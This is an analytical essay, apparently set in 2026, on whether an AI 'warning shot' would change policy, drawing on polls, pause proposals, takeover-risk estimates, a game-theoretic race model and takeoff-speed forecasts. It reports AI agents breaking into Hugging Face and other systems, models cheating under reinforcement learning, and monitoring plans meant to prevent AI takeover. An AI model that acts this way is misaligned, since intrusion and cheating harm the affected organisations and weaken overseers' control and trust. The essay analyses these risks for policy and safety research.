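The most quoted poll came from AP-NORC, a research partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults thought AI technology in the country was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September.

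A single poll like this can't show that the breach changed anyone's mind, because the same people might have given the same answers in June. By late September, Americans had also heard Amodei's warning and the public fears of several Anthropic researchers, which could have influenced their answers too.

Comparing polls that word their questions differently can be badly misleading. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The difference may not reflect a rise in concern, because it is much easier to be "somewhat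 concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen than to call it likely.

Only repeated questions are much use, and few of them cover the right months.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | Little different in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
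| The same, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% in late 2024 | 30% in August 2026 |

Quinnipiac's comparison is the best of these. Its two polls, taken six months apart, found almost no change. Each has a margin of error of three points, so the comparison could miss a real shift of up to about four points, and a small effect is still possible. The question was also about people's daily lives, which the breach hardly affected. Someone could become much more afraid of rogue AI and still find a chatbot useful at work.

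The YouGov question is more relevant, since it asks how concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2026 with 2023, and YouGov (2025) had already found the same concern rising during 2025, well before the breach. The figures from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) also cover too long a period to isolate the effect of one event. Pew Research Center (2026) provides a good baseline because it surveyed adults just before the breach, between 22 and 28 June. It found 52% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, a share that had barely changed since 2023.

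All the growth in concern in the YouGov results was among liberals, which is worrying for anyone who hopes for a broad coalition. The partisan pattern is like the one after mass shootings. Conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals in 2023 but are now far less concerned.

Campaigners noticed this difficulty and thought the breach might help. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an attempt to persuade people of catastrophic risk by citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When the full extent of the breach came out, the researchers rewrote their script. In the first round, people had also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This supports Lifland's view that the public can back a useful response without understanding the main danger.

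Support for rules was very broad in September. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. When asked about pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

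The breach had exposed a danger from autonomous agents, but people were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52% in the Quinnipiac poll) than about autonomous agents doing so (33%). They may also care too little about AI to press politicians on it. In Jain's June poll, only 6% of voters named it as one of their two most important issues.

### What would have happened anyway

Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models within days of OpenAI's admission, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. If the agents had left Hugging Face alone, senators could have held much the same hearing about one of these. But OpenAI's admission may have made the other disclosures more likely, by prompting companies to search their records or by making it less embarrassing to confess. If so, there might have been very little public evidence that summer without the Hugging Face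 breach.

The September alarm also had causes other than incidents. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, saying the two companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) describes lawmakers as apparently responding to his resignation too. Hawley's letter cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards partly to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, which it would have had to deal with in any case.

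Some of the pressure on Congress would have existed even if no AI agent had misbehaved, because Americans were also becoming more worried about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of American workers who were very or somewhat concerned that AI would make their job obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

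Only some of these alternatives count against warning shots as a whole, which is what Lifland asked about. If an Anthropic or Meta incident would have had the same effect, the Hugging Face breach was unnecessary, but warning shots still mattered. Job losses and a resignation over company culture do count against warning shots, because they could have produced the same laws without any AI incidents. Suppose Congress now has a 30% chance of passing a strong AI law within two years, but would have had a 27% chance without this breach and a 15% chance without any AI incidents. The breach alone then adds three percentage points, and all the incidents together add 15.

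### How much difference it made

The argument that the breach mattered rests mainly on its effects inside companies. It made a leading developer stop some of its most important training, at real cost, and monitor work it had previously left unwatched. It also gave others a vivid example. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents closely resembled what had just happened at OpenAI, and a Republican senator who wanted companies to pay for the damage they cause now had a case to investigate. Nobody died, and the lesson came with much less harm than those of thalidomide or the *Exxon Valdez*.

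A sceptic can reply that OpenAI was fixing an embarrassing security failure, as any company would, and that it kept developing stronger models. The president refused to slow down, the one good comparison of public opinion before and after shows little change, and senators from both parties again raised the fear of losing to China. Congress also has a poor record with technology. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, and little came of it.

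The evidence fits Birkland's finding that a focusing event changes what people discuss more easily than it changes the law. It also suggests that Lifland's chain is missing an important part, companies that act on their own. The alignment community played a role, since METR and Redwood Research produced the report that renewed the alarm, but OpenAI had begun responding before that report existed.

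The absence of a law so far is only weak evidence that the incidents of 2026 won't lead to one. Congress passed the drug law of 1938 and the oil law of 1990 the year after the disasters that prompted them. Suppose the incidents gave a strong AI law a 30% chance of passing, and a law that was going to pass had a one-in-five chance of passing by early December. Its absence should then lower the estimate only to about 26%. The Congress most likely to pass such a law also does not meet until January.

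## Whether the response would change the outcome

Governments or companies could carry out a good plan in full and still fail to prevent catastrophe. Lifland expected this to happen 95% of the time. The remaining 5% chance of success depends mostly on how hard it is to align AI, which nobody knows.

Imagine 100 worlds with no warning shots. In ten, alignment is so easy that developers get it right anyway, so Lifland's question leaves these out. In 85, it is so hard that no realistic response would help. In the other five, developers would fail if they carried on as usual but would succeed with extra time or care. A good response would save those five of the 90 worlds otherwise headed for catastrophe, or about 6%, which is close to Lifland's figure. If alignment were easy in 40 worlds, too hard in 30 and somewhere in between in the other 30, the same response would save 30 of 60, or half.

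Someone who thinks alignment is either easy or almost impossible should therefore see little chance that any response would change the outcome, but that chance should be much higher than 5% for someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard.

### How a response could prevent doom

Buying time for safety research helps if researchers would otherwise solve the problem slightly too late. Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this is far too short, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI systems helped with the research. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so Lifland concludes that the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

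Extra time may help more once researchers have advanced systems to study. Bensinger once made rough guesses about a world that builds human-level AI in 2050 with a 10% chance of survival. In these guesses, delaying the AI by ten years would raise that chance to 20%, saving about 11% of the worlds that would otherwise be doomed. Giving researchers 15 years to work with the finished systems before anyone could destroy the world would raise it from 10% to 55%, saving half of those worlds, but Bensinger did not expect anyone to get those 15 years.

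Ending the race between developers helps if companies know how to make AI safer, or could find out at a reasonable cost, but skip the work for fear that a competitor will overtake them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One limit would use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that this would be useful but that other proposals would do more. They also warn that developers could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would look worse at predicting ordinary text than it was.

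A truce achieves much less if nobody knows how to align an advanced system. The companies would then make the same mistakes more slowly, and the only benefit would be what researchers learned in the meantime.

Preventing anyone from building dangerous systems requires the least optimism about alignment, because it could work even if alignment took 50 years to solve. The draft international agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes this approach. But every country able to build a dangerous system has to comply, and the halt has to last until alignment is solved. If it collapsed after three years, researchers would have had three more years to work on alignment.

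### What political will might be worth

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, A to E, for decreasing levels of political will. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation, which gives researchers about ten years for safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then quickly hands further work to AI systems, perhaps by makeshift methods. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support and limited computing power.

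Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, which has the least political will. If the extra effort never caused a takeover that would otherwise have been avoided, moving from Plan E to Plan A would prevent 68 of every 75 takeovers, or 91%, which is 18 times Lifland's figure.

Much of the difference comes from comparing the two extremes. Plan A requires cooperation on a scale that governments would be very unlikely to agree to within months of an incident. A warning shot that lowered the risk from 75% to 65% would prevent only 13% of takeovers. Greenblatt's numbers are also one researcher's judgement, and avoiding a takeover does not guarantee a flourishing future. Still, anyone who finds the numbers roughly plausible should think 5% is too low for a strong international response.

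### Why a six-week delay became two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, but a company might well respond to a warning shot with a similar delay.

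Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The main reason is that Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas on the models they already have and use the best ideas when the big training run begins. One large model arrives later, but most of the discoveries that later models depend on are not delayed.

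Competitors would limit the effect even if the company stopped all work. Suppose Anthropic would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and a competitor would reach it in 13. If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks, the world would gain only one month, because the competitor would still reach the capability in month 13.

The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effect of several stronger measures:

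| Measure | What it postpones | Median or rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | AI that can fully automate AI research | 2 weeks |
| The same | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait before each new model helps | AI that can fully automate AI research | 2 months |
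| The same | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable | Intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself | 1 year |

A 14-day wait causes more delay than a single six-week pause because it applies to every new model, so the lost time adds up. But researchers can still use the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) say in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that this is why even a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

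There is little reason to trust the exact number of days, since it comes from a model of a process nobody has yet observed, but the reasons for expecting a small number are easier to accept.

The cap would do the most because it limits the research itself. Larsen and Dean (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) still think a year would most likely be too short to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more lasting. In 2022, Larsen was more hopeful about shifting resources.

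These delays are all much shorter than the ten years in Greenblatt's Plan A, and there may be little time left to act. Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

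Anthropic's delay could matter more than it does in the model if other companies copy it. Amodei believes that good practices spread through competition for staff, because companies become much more interested in a safety practice when people who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would increase safety work even if it didn't delay dangerous AI.

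### Karnofsky's argument that modest effort might be enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that humanity might avoid an AI takeover even if it handled the danger badly. He put the chance above 10% even if the groups working on the problem did not grow, gain influence, or make any surprising discoveries.

AI systems around human level might be fairly easy to align. If not, simple precautions might still be enough. Developers could train some AI systems to look for signs of danger in others, or try hard to provoke bad behaviour in a model before releasing it. Companies might do this only to avoid lawsuits, but it would still help.

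Aligned systems could then greatly outnumber misaligned ones and take over much of the safety research. They might find a cheap way to align more advanced AI, or demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments agree to strict rules. They might also become so good at repairing security holes that people could contain even very capable AI. Karnofsky expected the whole effort to be messy, with good ideas ignored and gaps in every precaution, but argued that such flawed precautions could still prevent a catastrophe.

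Karnofsky discussed three objections. AI might pass human level too quickly for anyone to use human-level systems. Even human-level systems might develop dangerous ambitions. Or attacking might be so much easier than defending that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. Karnofsky thought each of these less than 50% likely. But if each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was right.

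Some later developments are also unfavourable. Karnofsky was hopeful partly because the models of the time learned mainly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning. He expected that to change for the worse, and reinforcement learning later rewarded some of the cheating that OpenAI found in its models after the Hugging Face breach.

The argument does not directly raise the 5%, because a world that muddles through without a warning shot was never doomed. But Karnofsky also believes the outcome is uncertain enough for every small improvement to help. In that case, many doomed worlds would fail only narrowly, and a moderate response could save them.

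The table shows the effect of a response that triples the odds of survival, for three different starting points.

| Chance of survival without a response | Chance with it | Share of doomed worlds rescued |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |

With a response of this strength, Lifland's 5% would be consistent with a starting chance of about 2.6%. Someone who agrees with Karnofsky that the starting chance is above 10% should use a higher number for the last step.

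That conclusion does not hold for someone who puts the chance of survival at 50% only because they cannot tell whether alignment is trivially easy or impossible. No response would help in either case, so they should put the probability of the last step near zero, however hopeful they sound.

A law about as strong as SAFE AI might gain several months to a year and make American developers more careful, but it would not bind anyone else. It might prevent catastrophe in about 10% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. A worldwide halt that began in time might prevent it in about 50% of them. The halt could fail in the rest because of cheating, because it collapsed early, or because countries lifted it before researchers had solved the problem. Both percentages are guesses, and anything from 3% to 25% would be defensible for the law.

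### Why a worse danger may not stop a race

A warning shot can also make matters worse, for example by speeding up a race between countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why fear of a shared disaster might not slow such a race, though most people would expect it to.

Two countries are racing to deploy the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, s the chance that the AI is safe, K the cost of deploying it, and C the loss that each country suffers if the AI is not safe. The expected payoffs are:

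deploying first = sV − (1 − s)C − K

letting the rival deploy first = −(1 − s)C

The disaster term, (1 − s)C, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country subtracts one from the other to decide what to do. The advantage of going first is therefore sV − K.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of safety is 60%, and deployment costs 10.

| Loss to each country if the AI is unsafe | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | Advantage of going first |
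|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −30 | −80 | 50 |
| 1,000 | −350 | −400 | 50 |

Deploying is a bad bet for both countries in either row, but each still prefers it to letting the other go first. Tan calls this range of conditions the **suicide region**. If a warning shot convinced both governments that the loss would be 1,000 instead of 200, the advantage of going first would still be 50.

In Tan's race, holding back offers no protection. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival holds back too, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the more the country has to lose by attacking.

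Fear can even make the race faster if each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each country gives its own AI a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's a 50% chance. Each then believes that going first also reduces the chance of disaster, so the advantage of going first grows with the loss, from 70 when the loss is 200 to 150 when the loss is 1,000. The governments most frightened by a warning shot would then hurry the most. Tan sees the same reasoning in AI executives who say they must stay ahead of less careful competitors.

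Liability changes the result because only the country that deploys has to pay. In the original example, with equal chances of safety, an extra penalty of 125 for deploying an unsafe AI has an expected cost of 50, which cancels the advantage of going first. The penalty would have to be 400, twice the loss each country would suffer, to make a country wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two countries together.

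Nobody could collect a fine after extinction, so Tan proposes that developers hand over the money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. They would lose it even if the AI turned out to be safe, which Tan's formula does not reflect. If the penalty is certain to apply, 50 would be enough to cancel the advantage.

Sharing the prize also helps. If the loser received about 42% of it, neither country in the example would gain by going first. Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led to liability or prize-sharing, so the model is mainly an argument against relying on fear alone.

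### How far to trust the race model

The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than −30. Suppose instead that each country thinks there is a probability q that its rival will deploy if it waits. Going first is then better only if:

sV − K > (1 − q)(1 − s)C

With a loss of 200, a country should go first if it thinks the rival is more than 37.5% likely to deploy. With a loss of 1,000, that threshold rises to 87.5%. A worse danger therefore deters both countries unless each is almost sure that the other will go ahead. Tan notes that cooperation can also be stable in a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon when the danger is large enough. That model describes countries deciding whether to race, whereas Tan assumes the race has already begun.

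This makes it valuable for the countries to be able to monitor each other. Tan agrees that good monitoring would calm the race while both were far from the finish, but warns that it could set off a final sprint once one country saw that the other was about to win.

Tan also treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a disaster would be, but an AI turning on its own developer would mostly be evidence of how likely one is. If it lowered the estimated chance of safety from 60% to 10%, the advantage of going first would fall from 50 to zero, even in Tan's original model. It might also persuade a government that its own AI was more dangerous than its rival's. If a country estimated its own chance of safety at 40%, its rival's at 50%, and the loss from a disaster at 1,000, it would do better to let the rival go first.

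Real races are more complicated in other ways. Tan assumes the two countries are alike and would lose equally in a disaster, though he argues adding more players would not change the main result. A lead of a few months might not give the winner everything. Liability is also much easier to impose on a company than on a government. An American court could make OpenAI pay, but nobody could force the United States or China to hand over a deposit.

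The model is a good reason not to expect fear alone to produce restraint, but it does not establish that a warning shot would fail, particularly if the incident showed that neither side could control what it was building.

### Investment, hasty rules and military rivalry

Bensinger worried that a warning shot could convince everyone that AI is extremely powerful and that they should invest much more in it. This has become less of a concern for private companies, which already know that AI is valuable. A shock could also lead them to invest less. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on heavy investment and that investors are easily frightened. Governments have more room to increase their spending, especially on defence.

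New rules could do harm too. Bensinger expected the strictest ones to appear where people already cared most about safety, which would slow careful researchers more than reckless ones. A government might also ban private development and build the AI itself, perhaps less carefully. Rules written in a panic could be hard to remove, and researchers who resented them might turn against safety work in general.

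All this rests on Bensinger's view that a good outcome requires people to understand many things correctly, while a warning shot changes only how frightened they are. Bensinger guessed that a warning shot in 2023 would have had an 85% chance of making no major difference, a 12% chance of making things much worse and a 3% chance of making them much better. Bensinger had low confidence in these numbers, which assumed a world with only a 1% chance of going well and so little left to lose.

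The same 12% would matter far more if doom were less likely. If the chance of doom were 20%, a harm of 0.16% would cancel Lifland's benefit. If one in a hundred of the bad reactions turned a good future into doom, the harm would be 0.12%, close to that threshold.

The most serious danger is that governments come to see AI mainly as a weapon. A government that knows little about advanced AI may regulate it for ordinary reasons, such as job losses or fraud. One that fully understands the risks of AI may want to stop everyone, including itself. A government between these two believes that AI will decide who dominates the world but not that anyone could lose control of it, so it has a strong reason to race. A warning shot could easily move an indifferent government to this middle position and no further.

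In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Both superpowers understood that nuclear weapons were terribly dangerous, but neither trusted the other enough to give them up, and an arms race followed. But in 1972 the same two countries agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because each could see that building more would only lead the other to build more missiles.

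The kind of warning shot matters here. An AI that escaped from an American laboratory on its own would be harder to blame on China than a cyberattack, although some senators brought up China even after the Hugging Face breach. In Tan's terms, military rivalry makes each side surer that the other will deploy, and when both are sure of that, a worse danger doesn't deter them.

### Survival without a flourishing future

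A response that prevents catastrophe may still not lead to a good future. A worldwide halt to AI development would need close control of chips and research, and officials with that control could stop everyone else's AI projects while secretly continuing their own. A small group with the only advanced AI might never have to give up power.

Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush signed a resolution authorising force against those responsible. Presidents were still using it more than 20 years later, in countries and against groups that few members of Congress had in mind when they voted.

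An order that stays in force until AI is "safe" could last forever if nobody defines the word. A better law would keep the limits on training until developers met published conditions, but any powers over ordinary people would expire unless the legislature regularly renewed them. Courts and outside experts would need to see the evidence behind each order.

Amodei wants a clear administrative process for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block them but doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor. Officials could abuse that uncertainty to punish a company that criticised them or protect one that supported them.

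The AI Futures Project tries to deal with both dangers in a plan it published in July. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, make companies more open about their work, and spread power across more companies and countries. Spreading power makes tyranny less likely, but it also means more people have to keep to the agreement.

A halt could also become permanent. wolajacy argues that this could happen because investors would leave and be hard to win back, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Never developing it would be a real loss if advanced AI could cure most diseases or end poverty. But humanity could survive, govern itself and do well without superintelligence, and it could try again later, which extinction would not allow. wolajacy also says computers would keep improving during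 a pause, which should make a later attempt easier.

A law like SAFE AI creates fairly little danger of tyranny, since it mainly regulates a few large companies. Perhaps 80% of the worlds it saved from doom would flourish, which would make the last step of the estimate about 8%, slightly above Lifland's 5%. A worldwide halt would give governments much greater powers for much longer, so perhaps only two-thirds of the worlds it saved would flourish, which would make the last step about 33%.

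## How takeoff speed changes each step

A law that takes a year to pass and another 18 months to take effect might prevent a catastrophe ten years away, but it can't prevent one eight months away. Takeoff speed therefore affects all four of Lifland's steps.

### What "fast" and "slow" meant in 2022

Lifland named Paul Christiano as a holder of the slower view and Daniel Kokotajlo as a holder of the faster one. In a passage quoted by the research group AI Impacts, Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

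In an online exchange about these definitions, participants put Christiano's probability of a slow takeoff at 70% and Kokotajlo's at 30%. Kokotajlo added that his own would be about 15% if "slow" were defined by Christiano's economic growth test. A takeoff meets that test only if companies deploy powerful AI widely for several years before anyone builds superintelligence, and Kokotajlo doubted they would have that long.

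The two views were closer than their names suggest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff "fast" if it lasted minutes to days, "moderate" if it lasted months or years, and "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries. On that scale, Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate.

Economic growth is also a poor guide to how long people have to respond. Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerated. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* adds that AI could improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test, because it might have little effect on total output until it was close to transforming everything. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and that part grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows 3%. After two years, total output is only 16% higher. The first one-year doubling begins shortly afterwards, with no four-year doubling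 before it, even though AI's contribution grew at a steady rate.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, once modelled this kind of gradual but rapid takeoff. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

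Thomas Larsen has since objected to the vocabulary of takeoff speed. Larsen thinks the term "slow takeoff" makes it easy to bring in unstated assumptions, such as that people will have woken up to the danger or that alignment will be much easier. Larsen would rather forecast the dates of milestones such as the automation of coding, AI research and the whole economy. One reply was that dates alone hide a disagreement about whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. But Larsen's objection matters for the four-step estimate, since a forecaster who raises every number because takeoff is "slow" may be assuming what the estimate is supposed to work out.

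### Where Christiano and Kokotajlo stand now

Christiano now expects a takeoff much closer to the fast view. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down, and described the risk of an AI takeover in that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Christiano also doubted that risk assessment and governance were mature enough to detect when things started to go wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the message as a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

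Kokotajlo has moved in the same direction. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff, would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November the whole group, including Kokotajlo, thought one was likely to arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

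The main reason was new evidence about how far AI research is already automated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

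Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but the companies' own figures are consistent with it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

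Automated research does not guarantee runaway progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The second claim requires that better AI supply much more research labour, that this labour be useful without more computing power for experiments, and that the extra research produce better AI. Davidson became much more confident that better AI would supply the labour, but still thought a shortage of computing power could make it less useful. Even if progress did not keep accelerating, Davidson expected full automation to make it two to three times as fast, and thought the world could not handle that.

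In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. So the slow view still has informed supporters, though Christiano is no longer clearly one of them.

### Calendar time and AI generations

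Legislatures and treaty negotiators need months or years to act, however fast AI improves. Engineers need new models to learn from, because each generation, meaning a model clearly more capable than the last, gives them another chance to see whether a safety measure still works.

Suppose a warning shot happens four model generations before the point of no return. Congress has three years to act if a new generation arrives every nine months, but only eight months if one arrives every two. Engineers can test a fix on the same number of models either way, but at the faster pace they must analyse each result in a few weeks. If ability instead made a single large jump after two quiet years, Congress would have plenty of time to legislate, but engineers would have no intermediate model on which to test a fix.

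The total delay from a waiting period between models depends on the number of generations. A 75-day wait repeated four times adds at most 300 days, and less if researchers keep working during the waits.

### What doubles every 3.6 months

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is the **time horizon**, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

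Most of SAFE AI's measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours would double five times in that period. It would grow 32-fold to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Inspectors who started on schedule would be examining very different systems from those Congress had in mind.

A wait of 60 to 90 days is only about 0.5 to 0.8 of a doubling time, so the horizon would grow by roughly 45% to 75%. That makes the wait easier to plan around, but it also means the wait provides little time.

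The horizon also grows while people investigate an incident. About six weeks passed between the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's detailed report, long enough for the horizon to grow by about a third. Anthropic took seven months to find its January break-in, long enough for the horizon to nearly quadruple. By the time people understand an incident, they may already be using much more capable models than the one that caused it.

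The doubling time seems fairly reliable for these tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the doubling time were 10% longer, the 32-fold increase would be 23-fold, and if it were 10% shorter, the increase would be 47-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress.

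It is harder to know whether the trend will last. If automated research cut the doubling time to 2.4 months, the increase over 18 months would be about 180-fold. If a shortage of computing power lengthened the doubling time to six months, the increase would be only eightfold.

A 32-fold increase in time horizon does not make AI 32 times as intelligent or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also cautions that its tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions, and that its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. A 27-hour horizon measures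 the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can safely work alone.

Real work inside AI companies is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's internal data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI observed. That is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, AI would reach a given level in real research about 18 months later than extrapolated. Naam found that the gap was growing, which would leave even more time.

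Models also do worse when success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none useful. This weakness might slow the automation of research. It might also make early warning shots more likely, since a model with poor judgement may attack too soon.

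The time horizon is useful here mainly for comparing how fast AI advances with how fast institutions act. It does not measure an AI system's goals or whether the system would deceive anyone. Nobody could have predicted from a chart of task lengths that Mythos 5.1 would attack so much less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations.

### A fast and a slow version of the estimate

The two versions below assume that catastrophe is the default outcome and consider only one response, passing a law about as strong as SAFE AI after a revealing warning shot. They start from the figures that seemed reasonable for that case: 40% for the event, 70% for the plan, 39% for influence and 8% for effect. Any number that differs from these is an assumption.

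In the fast version, the point of no return is one year and three AI generations away, and a warning shot leaves about six months to respond. In the slow version, the point of no return is five years and eight generations away, which would require AI progress to slow well below METR's current trend.

| Step | Fast version (assumed) | Slow version (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| A revealing warning shot comes in time | 27% | 50% |
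| A usable plan is ready | 50% | 80% |
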